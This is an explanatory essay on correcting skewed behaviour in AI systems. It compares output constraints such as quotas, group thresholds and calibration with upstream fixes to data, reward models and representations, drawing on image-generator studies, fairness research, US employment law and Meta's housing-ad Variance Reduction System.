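# Correcting Skewed AI Behavior by Constraining Outputs or Fixing Causes

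## Where a skew can be corrected, and what counts as correcting it

AI systems learn systematic tendencies from very large collections of examples, most of them made by people. A tendency is a lean in what a model does across many inputs, not in a single output. For example, a résumé screener may favor one group of applicants, or a chatbot may favor one side of a political dispute. Developers can try to correct such a lean in two broad ways. An output constraint is a rule on what the system may or must output, and it leaves the source of the tendency unchanged. An upstream correction changes the training data, the reward or the internal representations from which the tendency arises. Either may bring a measured number to its target, but systems corrected in these two ways can still behave differently in cases that nobody measured.

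Image generators, programs that draw pictures from written requests, usually draw a woman when asked for a nurse and a man when asked for a chief executive. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) requested 50 pictures for each of 30 professions. Two of the four generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, drew every nurse as a woman and every chief executive as a man. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared six generators on hospital professions and found that all six drew only female nurses.

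### The stages at which a developer can act

The earliest stage at which a developer can correct a skew is the training data. A generator learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and a developer can add, remove or reweight them so that the word "nurse" appears with men more often. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, estimated how much of the skew such counts explain. They labeled the people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, then compared the share of women pictured in each of about 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", with the gender bias of models trained on that collection or a similar one. A linear fit between the two accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the models' bias. The rest may come from indirect associations between words or from the training process itself. This is a correlation,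 since the team did not retrain a model on rebalanced pictures, but it suggests that equal counts alone would leave part of the skew in place.

Supervised fine-tuning follows this first round of learning. It trains the model to imitate a smaller set of example responses, which could include male nurses and female executives. Many developers then use a reward model, a second model whose scores determine which outputs training reinforces. If the reward model scores female nurses higher than male ones, training will push the first model toward producing female nurses.

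Scorers do have such preferences. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, gave widely used reward models sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. The models tended to score men higher for male-dominated jobs and women higher for female-dominated ones, though they scored men higher for a fair number of majority-female jobs too. Human raters are one likely source of such preferences. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that several reward models trained on people's choices between pictures give higher scores to attractive faces.

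A developer can also work on representations, the patterns of internal activity by which a model encodes concepts. Researchers often approximate a representation as a direction in a space of numbers. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) describes one such method, Embedding Arithmetic. It takes the numbers for a request that names a group ("a photo of a female nurse"), subtracts those for the same request without the group, and averages the difference over many professions. Adding this average to the numbers for a new request shifts the picture toward that group.

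The remaining stages do not change the model itself. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and an image service can get a similar effect by rewriting each request. Hammad and Sowah saw OpenAI's DALL-E 3 expand "A Doctor" into a paragraph about a South Asian woman in a clinic; the same system drew 78% of chief executives as women. Choice of output means generating several pictures and delivering only some. In the last stage, filtering, a separate program inspects finished pictures and blocks or replaces those that break a rule. The stages are not fully independent, because developers use the same reward models to select training data, guide training, choose among candidates and filter the results. As Abdel Magid and colleagues point out, a skew in one reward model can therefore enter at several stages.

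Surveys of the field sort corrections by stage. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) uses four groups, running from changes to the model's inputs to changes to its outputs, and notes that bias may persist at each. The stage of a correction doesn't determine how deeply it changes the model. A developer can edit a model's representations while it runs without changing its weights, the numbers that training sets, and the skew returns when the edit is switched off. Training does change the weights, but it may teach only a narrow rule about outputs. For example, a generator fine-tuned on portraits of female executives could learn to draw those portraits but remain skewed in every other kind of scene.

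### What a quota governs

Suppose an image generator shows women in 90% of its pictures of nurses and 10% of its pictures of chief executives, and users ask for 100 of each. A quota is an output constraint that fixes each category's share of the pictures. The developer can define it over all pictures or separately for each occupation.

| Rule | Women among 100 nurses | Women among 100 executives | Women among all 200 |
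|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% over all pictures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% for each occupation | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The overall quota changes nothing because the two skews cancel out, so the generator already meets the target. When demand is unequal, the quota forces a change, but the change may not help. If users request 300 nurses and 100 executives, women appear in 70% of the pictures. The developer can bring that down to 50% by drawing 63% of nurses as women and leaving executives at 10%.

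The quota for each occupation does change both shares, but it may still miss bias in a picture of an executive with an assistant, where the old association can determine who gets which role. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) tested this on DALL-E 3. They asked for one person at a time, then for two people side by side, one in a job stereotypically associated with men and the other in a job associated with women. Their stereotype score runs from −100, where everyone contradicts the stereotype, to 100, where everyone fits it. For the male-associated jobs, the score rose from −30 in single portraits to about 50 in pairs, which means men held those jobs in roughly 35% of the single portraits and 75% of the pairs. Over 74% of the two-person pictures showed a gender-occupation bias. The single-person sample had only three pictures per job, and DALL-E 3 is now an old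 system, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. An audit of the portraits alone would have suggested that the generator leaned slightly toward female executives.

A developer could add a quota for pairs, but larger groups would raise the same difficulty, because a constraint controls only the quantity it is written for, and someone has to think of that quantity first. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön generated scenes of two to four people and measured how far the racial mix across all pictures departed from equal shares (0 is balanced, 1 is a single group) and how varied the people were within each picture (1 is the most varied). On the generator FLUX.1-Dev, Embedding Arithmetic reduced the imbalance across pictures from 0.75 to 0.08, but it also reduced the variety within pictures from 0.52 to 0.29, because it applies one correction to the whole scene and moves everybody in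 it the same way. Nurses, for example, differed more from one picture to the next but looked more alike within each picture. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's own method, which locates each person and steers each separately, scored 0.30 for imbalance across pictures, which is worse than Embedding Arithmetic, and 0.79 for variety within them, which is far better.

### Skewed relative to what

Calling the generator skewed assumes a baseline. The table above uses equal shares, but the baseline could also be shares in the working population or whatever the user asked for.

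In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) scored the same 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion against both an even gender split and US workforce figures. Whether the newest version was fairer than the oldest depended on the benchmark. It was no better when measured from an even split, with the average occupation 29.1 points away, compared with 28.9 for the oldest version. But the average shortfall of women relative to the workforce figures fell from 27.1 points to 20.4.

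By the same figures, women are 87% of US nurses and 31% of chief executives. Against that baseline, the imaginary generator is nearly right about nurses, at 90%, and 21 points short on female executives. A 50% quota for each occupation would raise its error on nurses to 37 points. Workforce shares can also be ambiguous. Gupta and Brown had to decide what "cleaner" means, because women are about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeepers. They used a weighted average of 46% and advise caution with it. The shares would differ in another country or year.

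People disagree about which baseline should apply, and measurement cannot settle the question. Those who favor equal shares argue that pictures shape beliefs about who can hold a job, so matching the workforce would perpetuate past exclusion. Those who favor population shares answer that a generator should depict the world as it is. Both camps usually make an exception for explicit requests, but this exception is easy to get wrong. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön say their method would redistribute the people even when the prompt is "four male doctors". Hammad and Sowah ask whether engineers, company leaders or the public should make the decision.

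### Four questions for any correction

Did the measured skew fall? This is the easiest question to answer, once someone has fixed a measure and a baseline.

A fix generalizes if it holds in situations unlike those used to make it. DALL-E 3's fix did not generalize, since the stereotype came back in images of two people instead of one.

Correcting a skew can slow image generation. In Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's tests, steering three people separately raised the time per picture from 7.8 to 14.6 seconds. Overcorrection, a new error that the correction creates, is often worse. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) added a diversity instruction to requests. The share of women in pictures of chief executives went from 0% to 100% in Grok-2 Image, from 50% to 90% in Google's Imagen 4.0, and from 0% to 60% in Stable Diffusion XL Turbo. With only ten pictures per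 condition, the exact percentages mean little, but swings from one extreme to the other are visible even in a sample that small. Overcorrection can also produce pictures that don't match the user's request, as Google found in February 2024 when it suspended Gemini's pictures of people.

Sometimes a model's skew matters only in its outputs. A firm that needs 20 stock photographs can count them and stop there. The underlying tendency also matters when the model's judgments feed other systems. A reward model that scores pictures of male executives higher may also select the training pictures for the next generator, and a quota on today's deliveries would not change that selection.

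### The general case for each approach

Output constraints are cheap and quick to apply, and anyone who can count the outputs can check them. People who cannot retrain a model can also use them. A business that rents a commercial generator, for example, has no access to its training data or weights, and Raza and colleagues describe upstream work on such systems as costly and opaque.

In *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI*, Buda, Primiero and colleagues (2026) start from the same premise, that retraining is expensive and scales badly, and offer a formal logic for checking a series of outputs against a target. In their toy example, a generator draws engineers, 75% of them men, and the target is an even split. The logic can be used to check whether the series so far is on target, how likely it is to stay there, and how many pictures to remove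 if it strays. After two men and two women, two of the four possible ways to reach six pictures stay balanced, which gives a probability of one half. This treats a man and a woman as equally likely at each step, a simplification they propose to relax; with independent draws at the generator's own odds, the probability would be three in eight. Restoring balance can mean discarding many pictures. In a series of nine men and three women, the largest balanced subset has six pictures, so the procedure removes half the series. The logic also counts only gender, so the remaining pictures could still show all three women in subordinate roles.

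The argument for upstream correction is that nobody can list in advance every scene, story or decision in which an association might surface, but changing the association itself could reach cases that no rule covers. Ranjan, Grover and Polyzou (2026) make this argument for language models in *POSITION*. In their view, reweighting or replacing words treats a symptom. A filter for neutral wording may turn "maternal leave" into "parental leave" in a passage about pregnancy care, yet miss stories whose protagonists always come from the majority group. Ranjan and colleagues also criticize existing upstream methods as expensive and limited to categories chosen beforehand.

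Their remedy has the model consult vetted documents as it answers, and applies a mathematical projection to its representations to make words for different groups indistinguishable while keeping occupations distinct. However, their published objective minimizes the distances among occupations as well as those among groups, so any positive weight on the occupation term also pulls "nurse" and "surgeon" together. They also support the remedy with earlier studies that examined each method separately.

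Results from image models are mixed on whether upstream corrections deliver the wider reach. *DebFilter* (2026), an edit to the internal workings of an image generator, sharply reduced the gender skew for "library assistant", but "secretary" and "receptionist" remained highly skewed, and a few occupations got worse.

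## Adjusting a classifier's scores after training

Output constraints predate image generators, and the best-studied ones apply to classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and applicants who will default. A classifier usually computes a score for each case and accepts the cases above a threshold. If its decisions are skewed, a developer can use postprocessing, which leaves the trained model unchanged and instead moves the threshold, rescales the scores or constrains the decisions as a set.

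### Equal error rates and group thresholds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that the simplest approach, hiding each applicant's group from the model, is ineffective because a model can often infer the group from other features. They also reject demographic parity, which requires the same acceptance rate for every group. A lender could meet that requirement by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates.

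Their own criteria, equalized odds and equal opportunity, compare people who have the same true outcome. Equalized odds requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in every group, and that unqualified people have the same chance as unqualified people in other groups. If D is the decision, Y the true outcome and G the group, then P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = g) must be the same for every group g, both for y = 1 (qualified) and for y = 0 (unqualified). Equal opportunity is weaker and requires this only for the qualified.

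Suppose a firm screens 200 people in each of two groups, and half of each group is qualified. A single threshold passes 80 of the 100 qualified people in group A but only 60 of the 100 in group B. The firm can achieve equal opportunity by lowering B's threshold until 80 of its qualified people pass. But unqualified members of B who score between the old and new thresholds will also pass, so false positives in B rise. The table assumes they rise from 15 to 35.

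| Rule | Qualified who pass, A | Qualified who pass, B | Unqualified who pass, A | Unqualified who pass, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 80 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| Equal opportunity | 80 | 80 | 20 | 35 |
| Equalized odds | 80 | 80 | 35 | 35 |

Equalized odds is harder to reach because the score is less accurate for B. No threshold for B passes 80 qualified people and only 20 unqualified ones, so the firm has to make its decisions about A less accurate. It can set two thresholds for A, accepting everyone above the upper one, rejecting everyone below the lower one and deciding at random in between. Hardt and colleagues say that a classifier that meets equalized odds must predict every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst.

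Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each rule on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. With one threshold for all races, the lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to get loans than white applicants who would have repaid. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under equal opportunity, minority applicants who would default also got loans more easily than white applicants who would default. Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity on the ground that it shifts the burden of poor prediction from applicants to the lender, and only the lender can pay for better data.

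Moving a threshold does not change the scores, so applicants within a group keep the same ranking, and the skew persists if the lender also uses the scores to set interest rates. The correction also does not depend on why the scores differ. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases to show this. In one, the score combines an applicant's financial record with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score uses only income, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. The statistics of outcomes, groups and scores are identical in the two cases, so no test that uses only these can distinguish them, and the threshold correction is the same for both. A developer correcting the cause could drop the language feature in the first case but would have no such feature to drop in the second. Hardt and colleagues recommend postprocessing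 only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

### Constraints on a whole set of predictions

Group thresholds are applied to each case separately, while other methods constrain the share of each label across many cases. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used one of these methods on models that describe photographs. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but the trained model labeled the cook as a man in only 16% of new cooking pictures. Its output was more skewed than its data because it had learned that cooks are usually women and relied on that association when a picture was unclear.

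Other activities showed the same pattern as cooking. Men made up 40% of the people "serving" in the training pictures, but only 12% in the predictions. Amplification was generally larger for activities that were more skewed in the training pictures.

The correction requires that, for each activity, the share of men in the predictions stay within five percentage points of their share in the training data. Nobody can check a share on a single picture, so the algorithm works on the whole test set:

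1. It labels every picture separately, as the original model would.
2. It counts men and women for each activity and finds the activities outside the margin.
3. For each of these, it adds a small penalty to the scores of the overused gender.
4. It labels all the pictures again with the penalties in place, and repeats the cycle up to 100 times.

The penalties first change the labels of pictures on which the model was nearly undecided between a man and a woman, which helps explain why accuracy hardly changed. On test pictures of activities, average amplification fell from 4.2 to 2.5 percentage points, or 40.5%, while accuracy fell from 24.14% to 24.01%. On a second task, recognizing objects in pictures with people, amplification fell by 47.5%, while the accuracy measure fell from 45.40% to 45.38%.

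After the correction, 102 of the 212 activities still exceeded the margin, down from 149, and the share of men among the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. The correction worked less well for activities with little skew in the training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bias there comes from the content of the images, so a penalty that ignores the image can't remove it. Even full success would only have returned the cooks to 33% men, the share in the training pictures, because the constraint treats that share as correct. Meta's later system for balancing ad audiences also adjusts shares across many decisions.

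### Dividing out a language model's lean

Language models can be biased toward an answer before they are given the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this bias in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by giving it a few solved examples followed by a new case. When a small version of the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, reordering the same four examples could raise its accuracy from 54%, near chance, to 93%.

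They traced the instability to three biases in GPT-3, which favored the answer that appeared most often among the examples, the answer that appeared last, and words common in its training text. When it sorted short texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Calibrated balancing rescales a model's probabilities by a measured amount to cancel a known bias. In one form, the developer keeps the instructions and examples but replaces the new case with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability, but GPT-3, given one pair of film-review examples, gave "positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, the developer divides each label's probability for a real case by its probability for the empty input, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

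For example, suppose the empty input gets 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's scores by the empty input's gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333. These sum to 2.190, so the corrected probabilities are about 0.39 and 0.61, and the predicted label changes from positive to negative. With two labels, this is the same as moving the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

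GPT-3's accuracy rose most on the task with 14 topics, where the full-size model went from 22.0% to 59.7% when given no solved examples. Most gains were much smaller, and in a few settings accuracy dropped slightly. The model's bias toward certain answers depends on the wording, choice and order of the examples, so the developer has to measure it again for every new prompt.

The method corrects a bias toward a label, but not a bias against a group. If a model scored reviews of films by women too low, an empty input would not reveal it, and dividing every review's probabilities by the same two numbers would not remove the gap between those reviews and reviews of other films.

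### Late correction compared with upstream methods

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested a common assumption among researchers that a model trained to be fair would lose less accuracy than one corrected afterwards with group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 setups, using six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records. The five main datasets came from a US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income or public health insurance, and the goal was equal error rates across four racial groups.

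In each setup they compared 20 kinds of model and trained 50 versions of each. Four kinds were standard learning algorithms with no fairness method, and the rest combined these algorithms with one of five upstream methods. Two of these methods alter the data before training, for instance by removing the correlation between race and the other features. The other three build the fairness requirement into training.

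Earlier comparisons had often put threshold adjustment at a disadvantage in two ways. They applied it to a weaker model than the one the upstream method used, and they required it to equalize error rates exactly while allowing the upstream method to leave some gap. Cruz and Hardt addressed the first problem with a step they call unprocessing. They reset each model's group thresholds purely for accuracy, including models trained to be fair, which showed how good the underlying scores were. They then took the most accurate model in each setup and adjusted its thresholds to every level of inequality in error rates, from zero upward. This addressed the second problem, because they could compare the adjusted model with each rival at the same level of inequality.

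The corrected model matched or beat every other model at every level, within the margin of error. A developer could take the most accurate scores available, choose thresholds for each group, and achieve anything an upstream method achieved.

This is the best evidence for correcting late, but upstream work may still be useful. On three of the five census datasets, an upstream fairness method trained the most accurate model. Cruz and Hardt infer that those methods helped by producing more accurate scores. Extra computing may be one reason, since one of the methods took about ten times as long to train as the standard algorithm.

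*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) seems to point the other way. It proved that correcting a classifier's scores after training can be no better than a coin flip, even when a fair and accurate classifier exists. In its example, with illustrative numbers added, half of all applicants are qualified. Group A contains 95% of the qualified applicants and 5% of the unqualified ones, and everyone else is in group B. A skills test gives the right answer for 90% of applicants in either group.

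A classifier that outputs only yes or no and is trained purely for accuracy will accept everyone in A, reject everyone in B and ignore the test, because group membership gives the right answer 95% of the time and the test only 90%. A developer who corrects the classifier afterwards can use only group membership. Equalized odds forbids treating the groups differently, so the corrected classifier has to give everyone the same chance of acceptance, and it is right half the time. Training with the fairness requirement from the start would have produced a classifier that uses the test, which is 90% accurate and satisfies equalized odds.

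The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of scores. Suppose the classifier in the example had reported the probability that each applicant is qualified:

| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 99% | 68% |
| Group B | 32% | 1% |

These scores still contain the test result. A threshold of 80% for group A and 20% for group B accepts exactly the people who passed, so late correction recovers the fair classifier. Hardt and colleagues had already proved more generally that if a score is close to the best possible estimate of each person's probability, then applying a separate threshold to each group gives a classifier close to the best possible fair one. Late correction fails when training has discarded information that a fair decision needs. This can happen when the model is trained to output only verdicts, not scores, or, as in a second example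 from Woodworth and colleagues, when it is allowed to use only a few features and the test is not among them.

Cruz and Hardt think the problem doesn't arise in their datasets because current algorithms for tabular data, especially gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, already produce scores close to the best possible. They did not test images or text, so their result may not hold for models that use them.

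### Language models that read tables

More recently, researchers have used language models to make the same kinds of prediction. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote out each person's record as text and asked a model to predict, for example, whether the person earned more than $50,000. Their main measure was demographic parity between men and women, calculated by dividing the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates by the higher, so 1 means the rates are equal.

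In one of the four methods, the model corrects its own labels. After labeling a batch of 40 people, it computes the share of positive labels for each gender. If the shares differ by more than 15%, it changes the labels of people it considers borderline. The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a 2024 model, before and after this correction. The last column measures how close the model came to equalized odds, again with 1 as the ideal.

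| Task | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1994 census | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.74 |
| Credit risk, Germany | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.89 → 0.66 |
| Public health insurance, 2018 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.77 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| Income, 2018 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |

The step nearly equalized the rates on the first task but lowered accuracy by six points. On the insurance task, it made the rates less equal. It also moved the model further from equalized odds on three of the four tasks. A model adjusted to equalize acceptance rates may do so by accepting the wrong people, the weakness Hardt and colleagues had pointed out in demographic parity.

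Changing the input often reduced accuracy less. One method gives the model solved examples of similar people and varies how many have positive labels, separately for men and women. On the 1994 income task, this raised the demographic parity of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 0.36 to 0.93 and lowered its accuracy from 0.83 to 0.80. The comparison with self-correction is loose, because the team tried self-correction only on larger models. They also used the test data to find the prompts with the best parity, so those figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

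Cherepanova and colleagues did not try group thresholds. Their closed models returned only labels, so there were no probabilities to threshold. Hardt and colleagues' method can still adjust bare labels by flipping some of them at random, but it then has the problem that Woodworth and colleagues described. It is therefore still unknown whether thresholds would work as well on a language model's probabilities as they did on census tables.

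### The US ban on adjusting test scores

In US hiring, the correction with the best evidence behind it is often illegal. Employers and agencies once used race-norming, which ranks each applicant only against others of the same race. A committee of the National Academies had recommended that a job-referral system based on a government aptitude test keep using score adjustments, possibly of this kind. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful, under the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

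If groups A and B in the worked example were racial groups, and the firm's score counted as an employment-related test, the statute would prohibit lowering the threshold for B, whatever the purpose. The law article *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) cites a 2006 federal appeals decision, *Dean v. City of Shreveport*, which held that separating civil service exam scores by race and sex amounted to using different cutoffs. The provision covers only employment, so it does not determine what a lender may do.

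An employer can't ignore the gap either. The same section of the U.S. Code makes an employer liable for a practice that falls more heavily on one group, even without intent to discriminate, unless the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer can also be liable for refusing to adopt a suitable alternative. Together, the two rules give employers a reason to correct the process earlier, such as by dropping a feature unrelated to the job or collecting data that predict performance better. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, another law article, argues that revising a process to remove unnecessary barriers is not discrimination, because it does not favor one group in decisions about individuals.

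That option may become more limited. Banks et al. (2026) warn that the Supreme Court's colorblind reading of the Constitution could invalidate laws that require, or even permit, a response to unequal group outcomes from AI. In December 2025, the Justice Department also rescinded its Title VI civil rights regulations on unintended disparities, which applied to recipients of federal funds.

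## Meta's balancing of housing ads under a legal settlement

US law bars employers from adjusting test scores by race, but the US government negotiated a correction to housing advertising that also acts on a system's outputs. In June 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to change how it chooses who sees housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) adjusts an ad's bids while the ad runs, to bring the gender and racial makeup of the people who see it closer to that of the people who could have seen it.

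### Skewed delivery without skewed targeting

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults near a city, and Meta decides which of them see the ad. Each time a user reaches a spot where an ad could appear, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

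total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. If the model predicts more clicks from women on an apartment ad, the ad will win more auctions to be shown to women, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. The US housing department, HUD (2024), warned in guidance on digital advertising that this can happen without the advertiser knowing.

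Auditors detect the effect by buying two different ads at the same time, for the same audience, and comparing who sees each one. If one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the targeting can't be the reason. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed the method in 2019 and found delivery skewed by gender and race. According to Imana and colleagues, later audits found skews in job and education ads that may violate anti-discrimination law.

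HUD filed a complaint against Meta in August 2018. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled the case at the same time. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. An earlier settlement had removed options for targeting housing ads by race or sex, so the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) also required Meta to reduce the skew that its delivery system allegedly introduced.

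### How the system changes an ad's audience

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system that they and other Meta staff built. It works in a loop:

1. **Set a baseline.** The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. People count in proportion to the number of ads they saw, so heavy users weigh more.
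2. **Count the impressions.** An impression is one display of the ad. Gender comes from users' profiles. Meta has no record of users' race, so it estimates race from surname and ZIP code, using census statistics. It processes impressions in batches and adds random noise to the totals, which makes it hard to work back to any one person.
3. **Measure the gap.** For each group, the system compares the share of impressions delivered with the share in the baseline.
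4. **Choose a direction.** When the ad enters an auction for a user, a neural network receives the direction of the gap and a numerical summary of that user's activity. It predicts whether showing this user the ad would narrow the gap. Gender and race have separate networks, and the bid goes up only if both favor it.
5. **Change the bid.** The system multiplies the bid by a fixed amount, large enough to put a housing ad at the top of the auction about 40% of the time. A second version also lowers the bid whenever it does not raise it.

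The auction then proceeds as usual, and new impressions update the count. Group thresholds require knowing each person's group, but these networks never receive a user's gender or race. They can work only if the activity summary correlates with both. The same kind of correlation makes hiding applicants' groups from a model ineffective.

Meta calls the size of the gap "variance", although it is not the statistical quantity of that name. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' baseline shares and their delivered shares. Suppose women are 50% of an eligible audience and receive 700 of an ad's first 1,000 impressions. The variance is

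½ (|0.50 − 0.70| + |0.50 − 0.30|) = 0.20

or 20 percentage points. For the ad to come within a 10-point limit, women's share must fall to 60%, which is equivalent to moving 100 of the 1,000 impressions from women to men. Meta cannot take back an impression, so the change has to come from later ones. If the ad gets another 1,000, an even split is enough, because women will then have 1,200 of 2,000. If it gets only 500 more, no more than 200 can go to women.

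Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions on Meta's live system for two weeks, measuring the share of ads that were more than 10 points from the baseline. Raising bids alone cut that share by 54% for gender and 30% for race. Both raising and lowering bids cut it by 76% for gender and 54% for race.

### The targets and the reviewer's results

The compliance metric is coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within 10 points or, under a stricter test, within 5. Targets for both tests rose in three steps during 2023. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department approved the choice. The table covers ads with at least 300 impressions and draws on Guidehouse's first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), and its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

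| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Result, Jan.–Apr. 2023 | Target from Dec. 2023 | Result, May–Aug. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10 points | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Gender, 5 points | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10 points | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5 points | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, sometimes narrowly. Guidehouse reported that when the full targets first applied, 81.3% of ads were within 10 points on race, compared with the required 80.1%. Even in mid-2024, about one ad in six was off by more than 10 points.

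The privacy noise makes individual measurements unreliable. In 2023, Guidehouse had Meta process the same invented users and ads 30 times, and the measured variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse, reducing coverage at the 5-point limit from 54.2% to 32.9%.

### Better ratios without better access

In the earlier example, the ad had 700 impressions for women and 300 for men. Meta could bring women's share down to 60% by showing the ad to more men. It could also reach 60% by cutting women's impressions to 450 and leaving men's at 300, but then no additional men would see the ad and many women would lose the chance to see it. The metric allows this second approach, which is called leveling down.

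The metric also counts impressions rather than people. If 600 women see an ad once each and 100 men see it four times each, women account for 60% of the impressions and the ad passes, even though it reached six women for every man.

Imana and colleagues tested whether access suffers in practice. They ran the same ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once without the label. Advertisers must label real housing ads, so the team used six other ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. They drew audiences from North Carolina's voter file, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta does not report viewers' race, so for the race tests they took Black voters from one set of media markets and white voters from another, then inferred viewers' race from their location. Each ad ran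 for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The team tested each ad on three audiences, separately for gender and race, which made 36 pairs of labeled and unlabeled ads.

The system did what the settlement required. It brought variance by race below 10 points in all 18 tests and below 5 in 15 of them, whereas variance exceeded 10 points in every test without it. There was less variance by gender to correct, since it was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

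But the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.02%. The hair product ad leaned toward Black users and women when uncorrected. With correction, it reached fewer women and fewer men in all three gender comparisons, although the system was supposed to help men. It also reached fewer Black users and fewer white users in one of the three race comparisons. In another race comparison, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other.

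These were small campaigns for products other than housing, so the exact percentages may not apply to a landlord's ad. The two copies ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, and may have faced different competition. The comparison also can't separate the system's effect from any other effect of the housing label. Still, one would expect an ad to lose reach when its budget is fixed and the system bids more for some users while passing up others who would have been cheap to reach.

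The loss isn't inevitable. Imana and colleagues also divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons with Meta's system, the separate campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. Ordinary housing advertisers also cannot target by gender or race, so Meta would have to divide the money itself. The researchers present the result as evidence that better designs exist, not as a finished alternative.

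### What the system leaves in place

Timmaraju and colleagues classify their system as post-processing because it changes the bid without changing the model that predicts who will click. If that model gives women a 3% chance of clicking and men 2%, multiplying the bid for men by 1.5 cancels the difference in that auction. The model still predicts 2% for men, so the difference remains wherever the multiplier isn't applied.

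The paired tests support this. All six race tests with university ads were within 10 points when the ads carried a housing label and outside that range when they didn't. Meta did not agree to cover education ads, so real university ads are delivered without the correction.

Extending the system to more kinds of ads may not help much either. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), a Meta vice president, announced that the company had extended it to US job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label. Black users received 60–65% of impressions with no label and 43–44% under the housing label, but 55–60% under the job and credit labels. Variance under those two labels stayed above 10 points. The test used only one ad with three audiences, but the system clearly changed delivery much less under the labels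 for which no court had set a target.

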